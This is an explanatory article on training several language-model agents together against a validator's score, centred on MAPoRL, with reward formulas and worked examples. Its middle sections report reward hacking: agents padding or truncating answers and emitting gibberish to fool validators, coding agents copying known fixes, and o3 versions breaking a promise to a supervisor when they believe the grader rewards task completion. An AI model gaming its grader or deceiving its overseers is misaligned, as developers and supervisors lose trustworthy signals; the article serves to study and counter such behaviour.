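# Training several language-model agents together on a validator's score: MAPoRL and later methods

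## Several language models trained on one score

A language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. Since 2023 researchers have had several models work on the same task, where they propose answers, criticise each other's attempts or split the job between them. In most of these systems people only improve the instructions, and the models themselves never change. In joint training, by contrast, several agents produce something together, a validator scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts all of the agents to make well-scored output more likely. An agent here is one language model, or one copy of a shared model, with its own role and its own context (the text it works from). A validator, which many papers call a verifier, is anything outside the agents that scores their output with a number. It can be a trained model, a test suite for code, a check against a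 known answer or another language model acting as a grader.

### One question, three agents

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), one of the first methods of this kind, includes a real episode about a school mathematics problem. A serum makes whoever drinks it grow an extra arm every three days and an extra leg every five days, and the task is to find how many new limbs the drinker has after fifteen days. The answer is eight (five arms and three legs).

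Three copies of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer separately, and all three are wrong. The first calculates five arms and three legs, but then assumes that a person can grow only one extra limb of each type and answers 2. The second also gets five and three, but answers 12. The third adds a growth spurt that is not in the problem, uses it to double the limbs, and answers 4. The validator, a model trained to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, scores them 0.168, 0.122 and 0.09 out of 1.

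In the second turn each agent receives the question again, along with its own first answer, the other two answers and the validator's score for each. Agents that had gone through MAPoRL's training all answered 8 at this point, and scored 0.845, 0.838 and 0.836. Untrained copies of the same model, starting from the same three first answers, got it wrong again. One of them even wrote a validator score of 0.932 into its own answer. (The validator gave it 0.13.)

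The full format has three turns. In the third, the agents revise again in the same way, and a majority vote over their final answers gives the group's answer. The vote only measures accuracy; the training reward comes from the validator's scores for the individual answers. In the experiment behind this episode, Park and colleagues trained with two agents and tested with three, and they trained only the second and third turns. They chose the episode to illustrate the format, so it doesn't show how often the format succeeds.

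### From a score to an update

To a learning algorithm, a language model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible next output a probability. The outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, has 32,000 of them to choose from at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolving with the Other You*, write as

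$$\pi(a \mid s_0) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(w_i \mid s_0, w_{1:i-1})$$

where $s_0$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $w_i$ its $i$-th token. In a debate, $s_0$ also contains what the agents wrote in earlier turns.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying one it is given. Something scores these answers, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. The score, or reward, usually arrives only after the last token, so a few hundred token choices share one reward.

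That number means little alone. A reward of 0.6 is a poor result on a problem where the model usually gets 0.9, and a very good one where it usually gets 0.1. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline for what the model would normally get. The basic rule, the policy gradient, moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}\right]$$

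In words: make each output $a$ more likely in proportion to its advantage $\hat{A}$, or less likely if the advantage is negative.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) puts a brake on this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several update steps on the same batch of samples, and found that the plain policy gradient then often makes destructively large changes. PPO tracks the ratio $r$ between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and maximises

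$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token with probability 0.10 has a positive advantage, raising its probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further brings no additional gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 brings no additional gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any limit, the average was −0.39. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward from the text so far. For language models, this takes a lot of memory and compute because the value model is often as large as the policy, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

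GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average serves as the baseline. *CriticSearch* (2025) gives the formula for attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is now the attempt's reward. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the limb problem and the validator gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two are right, the values are +1 and −1. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every difference is zero and the comparison teaches the model nothing. Every token of an attempt gets the same value, as *Reinforcement Learning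 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and that includes the sensible steps of an attempt that went wrong at the end.

### Individual, partly shared and fully shared reward

Training several agents together requires a rule for turning their scores into rewards. Suppose three agents' answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Individual reward gives each agent its own score. Fully shared reward gives all three the same number, such as the average, 0.37. Partly shared reward mixes the two. If each agent's reward is half its own score plus half the average, the first agent gets 0.63 and the other two get 0.23 each.

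Individual reward makes it clear who did what, but it gives an agent no reason to help the others. In the limb episode, the first agent's answer scored 0.168, although it had the right counts of arms and legs and so was probably useful in the other agents' prompts. Park and colleagues try to capture this kind of influence with the reward they propose in their main text, which adds the whole group's later scores to the agent's own. This makes the rewards "aligned but not fully identical" across agents.

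CORY, the method of Ma and colleagues, is a clear case of fully shared reward. It makes two copies of one model. The first, the pioneer, answers the question, and the second, the observer, answers after receiving the pioneer's attempt. Both then get the sum of the two scores, so if only one agent succeeds, each gets 1. The agents can no longer gain at each other's expense, but the reward doesn't show which of them earned it. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. Sharing the reward also allows free-riding, where one agent contributes little and still collects the team's reward.

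### Which agents learn

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes multi-agent systems that arrange models through prompts from those that change the models' weights by further training. In the first kind, the weights stay fixed, so the models don't learn from one problem to the next, however long they debate.

Co-training means updating two or more agents in the same training run, on episodes they produced together, so that each agent's partners keep changing while it learns. If only one agent is trained, it can adapt to its partners' habits, good or bad, but they never adapt to it. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines co-evolution as requiring at least two units that both change and put pressure on each other, so exchanging messages is not enough. This definition is broader than co-training because it includes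 changes to an agent's memory or tools as well as its weights.

### From frozen debaters to MAPoRL

The debate format comes from Du, Li and colleagues' *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They had several copies of a ChatGPT model answer a question separately, then added the other copies' answers to each copy's prompt and asked it to update its own, without changing any weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy got 77% right, a majority vote among three got 81%, and three agents debating over two rounds got 85%. The margins of error were around four points, so debate's lead over voting is uncertain.

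Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the debate with the same prompts on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, where Du and colleagues had used 100. A debate among three agents with two revisions uses nine responses, so they made the comparison fairer by using a majority vote over nine independent responses as the baseline.

| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate among three agents |
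|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one revision) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two revisions) |

A single response scored 76.7%, so debate did help. But the second revision added nothing, and voting without discussion did better with the same number of responses. These results come from one 2023 model on one benchmark, so they don't establish a general rule about debate. They do undercut the simplest argument for debate, that agents get closer to the truth the longer they talk. Park and colleagues cite the result as part of their motivation. They argue that nobody had trained these models to collaborate, so there was no strong reason to expect them to be good at it.

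Two papers from early 2025 describe training the whole group by supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce chosen texts. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) ran debates among copies of one model and used the final majority vote as a stand-in for the correct answer. Each copy that wrote first answers then trained on its own answers that matched the vote. Separate copies, the critics, trained on debates that ended in agreement with the vote, including debates in which an agent corrected a wrong first answer. Over five rounds, Phi-3's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 58.8% to 66.0%. A single model trained on its own debate output stopped improving after one round and then got worse, which Subramaniam and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in its answers. The method has no outside validator, so if the group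 agrees on a wrong answer, the agents learn it.

*SiriuS* (Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) did check against known answers. Its agents have fixed roles, such as a physicist, a mathematician and a summariser working in sequence. When the final answer is correct, each agent's contribution is added to that agent's training set. When it's wrong, an extra agent with access to the correct answer writes feedback and the original agent tries again. If the retry succeeds, the system rewrites it as though it were a first attempt. With GPT-3.5-turbo, accuracy on college chemistry was 38.5% for a single model, 50.8% for a team using prompts alone and 56.9% for the trained team. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which steps in a successful episode mattered, so they train on all of them, including any that were useless.

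They also tested whether both agents in a trained pair matter, by replacing one with its untrained version. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, accuracy with GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 74.2% to 72.0% or 73.2%, depending on which agent they replaced. That is a difference of five to eleven answers out of 500, which could easily be noise. Even a drop too large to be noise would show only that training both agents works better than training one. To show that the agents need to train together, they would have to be compared with agents trained separately.

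Researchers had also begun training groups of models with reinforcement learning before MAPoRL. CORY (October 2024) trained its two copies with PPO, but the purpose was to produce a single better model, and either copy can work alone after training. *MALT* (December 2024) trained a generator, a verifier and a refiner as a team. It sampled each role many times, graded the final answers against known solutions and passed the grades back to the earlier steps, so that the models learned from incorrect attempts as well as correct ones.

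MAPoRL followed in February 2025, within weeks of the two fine-tuning papers, and Park and colleagues presented it that July at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They describe it as among the first works to train a whole system of language models to collaborate using reinforcement learning. The word "among" seems fair, given CORY and *MALT*. MAPoRL took the debate format from Du and colleagues, co-trained the agents with a version of PPO, and used a trained validator to supply the reward. Fine-tuning on selected examples just drops low-scoring answers from the training set, whereas MAPoRL also learns from low scores by making answers with a negative advantage less likely. It also makes the agents depend much more on the validator, because they train directly to raise its score, whether or not the score is right.

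## How the validator scores an answer, and how agents exploit it

While the agents train, MAPoRL's validator takes a question and an answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1, without using an answer key. Park and colleagues see working without one as the validator's main attraction, because a perfect validator of this kind would let agents train on questions that nobody has answered yet, such as those people type into a chatbot.

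### Building MAPoRL's validator

The validator is a language model, by default a compressed copy of Phi-3 with an extra layer that outputs a single number instead of the next token. To train it, Park and colleagues had Phi-3 write 100 solutions to each of the 7,463 training questions in GSM8K. They threw out solutions in the wrong format, compared the remaining final answers with the known ones, and randomly picked 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions per question.

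Some questions were too easy or too hard for the model to produce both 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions. If there were no correct solutions, the researchers showed the model a correct example from the dataset and had it write more. If there were no incorrect ones, they had it write a solution with a trivial error. This gave them 40 solutions per question, or about 299,000 in all. They did the same for ANLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a short text, with ten correct and ten incorrect solutions for each of 10,000 questions.

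When half the solutions to every question are correct, a validator can't predict from the question alone whether a solution is correct. Without this balance, it could do quite well just by learning which questions Phi-3 usually gets right.

The validator learns from partial solutions as well as finished ones. If a solution's final answer is correct, every opening stretch of it gets the label 1, and otherwise every opening stretch gets 0. In the limb problem, the calculation of five extra arms gets a 1 in a solution that ends in 8 and a 0 in a solution that ends in 2, although the calculation is right both times. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss

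$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j,x}\left[\,y_{ij}\log V_\theta(q_i, s_{ij}^{1:x}) + (1-y_{ij})\log\left(1-V_\theta(q_i, s_{ij}^{1:x})\right)\right]$$

where $V_\theta$ is the validator's output, $q_i$ a question, $s_{ij}^{1:x}$ the first $x$ tokens of its $j$-th solution, and $y_{ij}$ the label. The formula in the MAPoRL paper lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would train the validator to give correct solutions 0 and incorrect ones 1, so this is surely a misprint.

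It may seem odd to give the same line a 1 in one place and a 0 in another, but this is what turns the output into a probability. Suppose a certain partial solution comes up many times, and a fraction $p$ of its continuations end in the correct answer. If the validator outputs $v$, its average loss is

$$-p\log v - (1-p)\log(1-v)$$

The derivative of the average loss is $-p/v + (1-p)/(1-v)$, which is zero exactly when $v = p$. With $p = 0.75$, an output of 0.75 gives an average loss of 0.56, while 0.5 gives 0.69 and an overconfident 0.99 gives 1.16. So the ideal output is the probability that the final answer is correct, given the question and the text so far. Park and colleagues prove this in general, assuming the validator is flexible enough to represent the right probability for every input.

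That probability applies to the balanced training set, though, not to Phi-3's ordinary output. For example, Phi-3 might normally get a question right nine times out of ten, with a particular opening appearing in 1% of its correct attempts and 2% of its incorrect ones. The ideal score for this opening is 0.33 in the balanced set, but 82% of Phi-3's ordinary attempts that start this way are correct. The damage to training is probably small, because the ranking of different solutions to the same question stays the same.

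The validator worked better when it trained only on the second half of each solution. Training it on the final answer alone was worse. If a score above 0.5 counts as accepting an answer, the validator judged 91% of answers correctly on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI. Phi-3, the model the validator came from, answers only about 61% of GSM8K test questions correctly on its own.

Individual scores can still be far off. In another of Park and colleagues' examples, a flag has 76 stars in three rows of eight, two rows of six and some rows of five, and the task is to count the rows of five. A trained Phi-3 agent reached the correct answer, 8, in a few clear steps and scored 0.224. An untrained Phi-3 agent gave the wrong answer, 24, and scored higher, at 0.312.

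Park and colleagues trained the validator and the agents on different questions. The agents trained on 12,800 problems from TinyGSM, a synthetic set modelled on GSM8K, and, for ANLI, on the 12,800 examples that follow the validator's 10,000. They say this keeps the agents from overfitting to the validator. The validator was trained on 40 labelled solutions to each of its questions and may have memorised their wording. If agents trained on the same questions, they could earn high scores by reproducing phrases from those solutions, and the 91% would be a poor guide to how reliable those scores were. Using separate questions removes this problem, but agents can still learn what the validator scores highly in general.

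### The agents also read the scores

From the second turn on, agents receive the validator's scores, as in the limb episode. The prompt describes a score as the probability that the answer is correct, describes the scores as generally reliable but not perfect, and instructs the agent to think about them. The validator's output is therefore used in the discussion as well as to determine the reward.

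This lets the agents improve easily by moving towards the highest-scoring answer without judging anyone's reasoning. That's sensible if the scores are right nine times out of ten. But it makes MAPoRL's gains harder to interpret, because training may partly teach agents to use the scores rather than to discuss. A scoring error can also do damage twice, because a wrong answer with a high score earns a reward and can then pull the other agents towards it in the next turn.

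Some of the talk about rewards ends up in the answers. In the flag problem, the Phi-3 agent's partner, a Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba, wrote "Reward reasoning validates as concise completion computation completion" and then also answered 8. It scored 0.903.

### Four exploits and their repairs

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. From the start, MAPoRL penalised answers that never ended or had no final result in a box. The penalty for a missing box was −10, ten times the validator's whole range.

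With only these penalties in place, the agents began to write very short answers with little reasoning. Park and colleagues added a penalty for answers under 50 tokens, but agents occasionally avoided this penalty by ending their answers with a different marker. On ANLI, agents also met the length requirement with meaningless text. Park and colleagues fixed this with a prompt that checks for proper reasoning, whether or not the answer is correct. This check was not necessary for the mathematics tasks.

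Agents also repeated short runs of two to five tokens. Park and colleagues subtracted 10 whenever a sequence occurred more than three times in a row, except for numbers, which can legitimately repeat. Some agents added punctuation or stray tokens after the boxed answer, so the researchers also penalized any text after the box.

Junk probably raises the score because the validator learned from ordinary Phi-3 solutions, and the proof about probabilities doesn't cover text that looks completely different. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such gaps because when one of many sampled answers happens to contain something odd and scores well, the update makes that oddity more common.

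Only the reasoning check assesses the quality of an answer. The other fixes count tokens or match patterns, and each closes a single loophole. The length rule shows the weakness of this approach, since it stopped short answers but encouraged filler. The reasoning check relies on a model's judgement, which agents might also learn to fool.

Park and colleagues report that reward hacking became much rarer in the final system, but they give no rates. Reward hacking can't directly inflate their accuracy figures, because those compare the agents' final answers with the known correct answers. They also used a language model to extract the final answers, so that better formatting wouldn't be mistaken for better reasoning.

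### Other ways to check an answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided trained validators for its R1 reasoning model because of reward hacking, as Park and colleagues point out, and relied on known answers and hand-written rules. That choice restricts training to questions with an answer key. Each of the common kinds of validator has its own limits:

| Validator | What it can score | How it tends to err |
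|---|---|---|
| Trained validator without an answer key (MAPoRL) | Questions similar to its training data | Accepts odd text; misjudges some ordinary solutions |
| Exact answer check | Final answers with a known correct value | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form; ignores the reasoning |
| Unit tests | Code that runs | Accept code that passes without doing the job; reject correct code when tests and instructions disagree |
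| Model grader with a rubric | Open-ended text | Credits criteria that the text only partly meets; misses faults that the rubric doesn't list |

Exact checks almost never accept a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used ones for mathematics and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But the checks also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for instance because an answer was written as "180 minutes" and the key had "3 hours". They reject more correct answers as models improve, because the models start to solve questions with more complicated answers.

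A language model can recheck answers rejected by rule-based checks. Huang and colleagues had a small model compare these answers with the answer key, then used the combined results of the rules and the small model to train a Qwen model. The Qwen model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that a strong model-based validator matters most when answers are hard to verify.

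Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and it accepted fewer wrong ones. But it failed as a source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward shot up, while GPT-4o judged the answers of the model being trained to be much worse. That model had learned to submit a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the validator accepted.

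This result is a reason for caution about the 91% and 92% for MAPoRL's validator. Those figures describe ordinary answers, and a validator can do well on such answers but fail when a model trains against it. This happened to Huang and colleagues' validator even though its task was easier, since it only had to compare each answer with the correct one.

They found that validators that give a verdict directly, without writing out their reasoning first, were much harder to fool. One of them was fooled by about 1% or less of each main type of attack, compared with up to 35% for the fine-tuned checker, and showed no sign of being hacked when they used it for training. MAPoRL's validator also outputs its score directly, but the agents still exploited it. The design probably helps, but it isn't enough when the validator has no answer key.

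Unit tests check what a program does when it runs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training tasks that come from real code changes on GitHub. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. Tests that meet this requirement may still check for something that isn't in the instructions, and some require a typo in the output because the original code contained it.

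Agents can also pass by looking up the original fix. A Qwen model retrieved a ready-made solution in about 4% of its training attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. The team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that checks the steps an agent takes to reach its solution. Across three versions of a standard coding benchmark, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

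Writing more tests is a less dependable remedy. When *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents richer visible tests, these helped agents that had the ability but lacked the signal, but could backfire when the task was difficult. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that test-gaming learned by one agent can spread to others in a team, and that code review reduces it but also rejects some genuine solutions.

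Medical advice and essays often have no test to run and no single correct answer. A common solution is to have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the model marks as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes the grader's biases part of the reward. These biases include favoring long answers, flattery, and statements that the answer is good.

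Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a model exploits its grader during training. They trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share that three leading models from different companies all rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

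A better grader solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong grader, the three outside models favoured the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include and only 9% to things it should get right or avoid, so the model learned to include more. The rubric caused this failure, and a more careful grader would only apply the same rubric more faithfully.

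*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model improves, and that the validator has to improve with it. The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues is consistent with this, at least for weak validators and long training runs.

### When validator and agents share a model family

If the validator is a language model from the same family as the agents, both can drift together until the score carries no information. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists this among the recurring failures of multi-agent training. Most of the survey's remedies detect the drift but don't prevent it. One exception is to train a critic on the results of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so the critic's standard comes from outside any language model.

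MAPoRL's validator and agents usually share a base model because, when Park and colleagues took solutions from one model and built the validator on another, the validator's loss didn't go down. I would be surprised if that held in general, since GPT models graded Qwen's answers well in experiments by both Huang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues. The problem may have more to do with using small, compressed models.

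Joint drift in the full sense also requires a validator that keeps changing, but MAPoRL trains its validator separately from the agents. The more relevant danger is a shared blind spot, where a Phi-3 validator gives a high score to a mistake that Phi-3 agents tend to make. Training the validator on Phi-3's own wrong solutions should reduce this risk, because it learns to reject those mistakes.

A second judge from another model family can catch both problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one every 20 training steps, and treats it as a sign of hacking if its scores and the training judge's move apart. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount, so it couldn't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The second judge can be wrong too, so agreement doesn't prove that the answers are good.

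### Learning to please the grader

The exploits so far are specific tricks, and a developer who spots one can usually block it. Reinforcement learning may also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, they asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

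Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its user when the grader rewards what the user prefers. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the code changes to match the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader. They also ran the test with company leadership and a fictional EU law in place of the users.

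o3 sided with the grader more and more during training. Its behavior in conflicts between the other parties changed little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to what they read. The trend was clear on average across 14 coding evaluations, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones.

A test of honesty gave the most striking numbers. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. In Højmark and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the rates of breaking the promise were:

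| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents. So it broke its promise most of the time even without them, and became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the same tendency. An open OpenAI model shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points. A version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards shifted by 86 points. The increase was smaller for a second model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

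None of these models were trained as part of a team, and o3 is far larger than MAPoRL's agents and went through much more reinforcement learning. The results are a reason to look for reward-seeking in jointly trained agents, but they don't show that it occurs there. MAPoRL does make reward-seeking easier in one respect, because its agents' prompts include the validator's score for every answer, while the o3 versions often had to guess what their grader would reward.

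## How validator scores become each agent's reward

When three agents debate for three turns, they write nine answers, and MAPoRL's validator scores each one. The learning algorithm requires a reward for each answer it trains on. Park and colleagues define three ways to calculate this reward from the scores, which differ in whether they include scores from later turns and in which agents' scores they include.

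### Three rewards from the same scores

Let $V_{t,a}$ be the validator's score for agent $a$'s answer in turn $t$, with $n$ agents and $T$ turns. The immediate reward is just this score:

$$R_{t,a} = V_{t,a}$$

The cumulative reward is a weighted average of the agent's own scores from the current turn to the last:

$$R_{t,a} = \frac{1}{Z_t}\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,V_{t',a}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}$$

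The influence-aware reward keeps the agent's own score for the current turn, but uses the whole group's average for the later ones:

$$R_{t,a} = \frac{1}{Z_t}\left(V_{t,a} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}V_{t',j}\right)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later turns less weight, and setting it to 0 makes all three rewards identical. Dividing by $Z_t$ keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Strictly, the influence-aware reward is an expectation over everything the agents might write afterwards, since the same first attempt can lead to different discussions. Each training episode provides one sample for estimating it.

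Suppose agents A and B discuss a problem for two turns, without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). A scores 0.2 and then 0.8, while B scores 0.9 and then 0.6. The group's average in the second turn is 0.7, so the influence-aware reward is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 for A's first answer and (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80 for B's. For comparison, the last row of the table gives a fully shared reward, which is the average of both agents' scores from the current turn onwards.

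| Reward | A, turn 1 | B, turn 1 | A, turn 2 | B, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Cumulative | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Influence-aware | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fully shared | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B's first answer may have helped A improve. If A had stayed at 0.2, B's influence-aware reward would have been 0.65 instead of 0.80, while its cumulative reward would still have been 0.75. The influence-aware reward therefore gives B an incentive to help A. B gets the extra 0.15 even if A found the mistake without help, but over many episodes, A should improve more often after helpful answers than after unhelpful ones.

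The influence-aware reward is only partly shared, because each agent's own current score always counts separately. No agent can respond to a final answer, so in the final turn there are no later scores to average and each agent gets only its own score. By contrast, the fully shared reward gives both final answers 0.70, although B's answer got worse and A's got much better.

### Which reward trained the agents?

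It is unclear which reward the paper uses. The main text presents the influence-aware reward, but the appendix on experimental settings names the cumulative reward, and the abstract describes the validator as scoring the final output.

If MAPoRL's agents were trained on the cumulative reward, an agent would gain nothing directly from its partner's success. The agents would still be trained together, but with individual rewards, so the results would not be evidence about shared reward.

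In the main experiment, Park and colleagues trained two agents on the second and third turns. Even the influence-aware reward would have linked the agents only weakly. Without discounting, half of an agent's second-turn reward comes from its current score, a quarter from its own final score and a quarter from its partner's final score. The third-turn reward doesn't depend on the partner.

### Bonuses for correcting and persuading

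Park and colleagues also add bonuses for changing an answer in the right direction and for getting others to do so. Four parameters each set the size of a gain and of an equal loss:

| Parameter | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | The agent corrects its answer when most of the others were already right | It abandons a right answer although most of the others were right too |
| $\alpha_0$ | The agent corrects its answer although most of the others were wrong | It abandons a right answer when most of the others were wrong |
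| $\beta_1$ | The agent is right, and the majority of the others moves from wrong to right | The agent is right, but the majority moves from right to wrong |
| $\beta_0$ | The agent is wrong, but the majority moves from wrong to right | The agent is wrong, and the majority moves from right to wrong |

The $\alpha$ bonuses apply to an agent's revised answer, and the $\beta$ bonuses apply to the answer it gave before the others changed theirs. $\alpha_1$ rewards taking good advice, and $\alpha_0$ rewards finding the right answer when the advice is bad. $\beta_1$ rewards persuading others of something true, and $\beta_0$ rewards mistakes that turn out to be useful.

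The limb problem shows why someone might want that. All three agents answered wrongly at first and correctly the second time, so each would earn $\beta_0$ for its first answer and $\alpha_0$ for its second. The first agent's correct counts justified the $\beta_0$ bonus, but the third agent would earn the same bonus for an answer that invented a growth spurt, because the bonus depends on what happened next, whether or not the agent's answer caused it.

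$\beta_0$ may also reward wrong answers. In one test, Park and colleagues set $\beta_0$ to 2 and $\beta_1$ to 0. If the others move from wrong to right, a wrong answer with a score of 0.1 earns 2.1 under the immediate reward, while a right answer with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9. A wrong answer loses the same bonus amount when the others move from right to wrong, but if they improve more often than they get worse, wrong answers gain more than they lose.

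An agent gets an $\alpha$ bonus for correcting itself but not for being right all along. This doesn't make a wrong first answer more likely, because the bonus goes only to the revised answer.

Setting the parameters equal removes most of these distinctions. If $\alpha_0 = \alpha_1$, the agent gains for any correction and loses for any new mistake, whatever the others answered. If $\beta_0 = \beta_1$, its bonus depends only on how the others changed, whether or not its own answer was right. Park and colleagues set all four parameters to the same value (0, 1 or 2) in their three-turn runs, so those runs did not test most of the distinctions. The benefit in those runs was modest.

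### Who decides whether an answer is right?

The definition of the bonuses doesn't specify how training determines whether an answer is right. Known answers are a more likely source than the validator's score, because Park and colleagues used the final answers in TinyGSM, the agents' training set, and the validator doesn't need them to produce a score. In that case the bonuses should be fairly reliable, but training with them would require an answer key, and MAPoRL would lose its main attraction.

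If the validator decides which answers count as right instead, its errors affect the reward twice, through the score and through the bonus. With a threshold of 0.5, the correct answer to the flag problem, which scored 0.224, would count as wrong, and an agent that switched to it would get no bonus. Worse, an agent could be rewarded for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the right answer scored 0.3, the wrong one scores 0.6, and the partner's answer also passes as right. With $\alpha_1 = 2$, the agent earns 2.6 under the immediate reward.

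Such errors would be common. When two agents train together, each bonus depends on three of the validator's judgements, two of one agent's answers and one of the other's. If the validator judges 91% of answers correctly and its errors are independent, at least one of the three judgements is wrong about 25% of the time.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, an open-source framework for training teams of models, avoid this problem in mathematics by checking every answer against the known solution. They credit their reward shaping to MAPoRL, but it works quite differently, because it compares an agent with its own past instead of with the other agents. If $R$ is the current score and $Q$ the agent's average over earlier turns, the reward becomes $R + \alpha\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is one of

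$$\Delta_{\text{margin}} = R - Q, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = QR - (1-Q)(1-R)$$

The margin version rewards improvement, while the quality version rewards consistency. In the example, A's score rose from 0.2 to 0.8, and A gets a margin of +0.6 but a quality term of 0. B's score fell from 0.9 to 0.6, and B gets a margin of −0.3 but a quality term of +0.5.

The quality term simplifies to $Q + R - 1$. Because $Q$ is already fixed when the agent writes its current answer, both versions multiply the current score by $1 + \alpha$ and then add or subtract a constant. If the baseline accounts for the earlier turns, the constant cancels and both versions train the current answer in exactly the same way, even though their incentives look opposite. They differ only if the baseline ignores them or if earlier answers also receive credit for later rewards.

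### One outcome for the whole team

In a debate, every agent answers the same question, so the validator can score each answer. When agents divide up a job, a planner's outline or a summary of some documents has no final answer to check. The obvious alternative is to score only the team's final output.

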